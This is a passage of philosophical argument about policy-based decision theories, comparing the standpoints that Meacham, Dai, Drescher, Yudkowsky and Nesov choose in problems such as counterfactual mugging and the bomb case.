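Theories that keep to a policy differ in their starting points. Meacham goes back to the beginning of the agent's life. A commenter on Dai's post suggested that an AI should do whatever its creator would have wanted when writing the code, which moves the starting point to before the agent exists. Dai went further and recommended that the AI care by default about every mathematical structure, in case they all exist. He also treated the weights on different worlds as part of the agent's preferences. On that view, someone who gives No-mega a lot of weight and refuses to pay may have made no mistake, because she cares about different worlds from someone who pays.

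If no earlier standpoint has special authority, a causal theorist will prefer the present one, since it takes account of everything the agent has learned. A defender of policies can answer that in many cases the choice of standpoint doesn't matter. In Drescher's problem, for example, leaving the thousand is the better policy from every standpoint at which the agent hasn't yet seen the boxes and the forecast still depends on her. But taking the left box in the bomb case is also the better policy from every such standpoint, so getting the same answer from all of them can't show that keeping to the policy is rational.

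Yudkowsky's argument from rewriting doesn't single out an earlier standpoint either. An agent who rewrites herself at noon has good reason to become someone who pays if a coin that Omega tosses later lands tails. She has no such reason if she already knows that the coin landed tails at eleven, because becoming a payer would only cost her $100. Nesov's agent is in that position. She made no earlier plan, so if she pays, she does it to follow a policy that she would have chosen earlier if she had been choosing one then.
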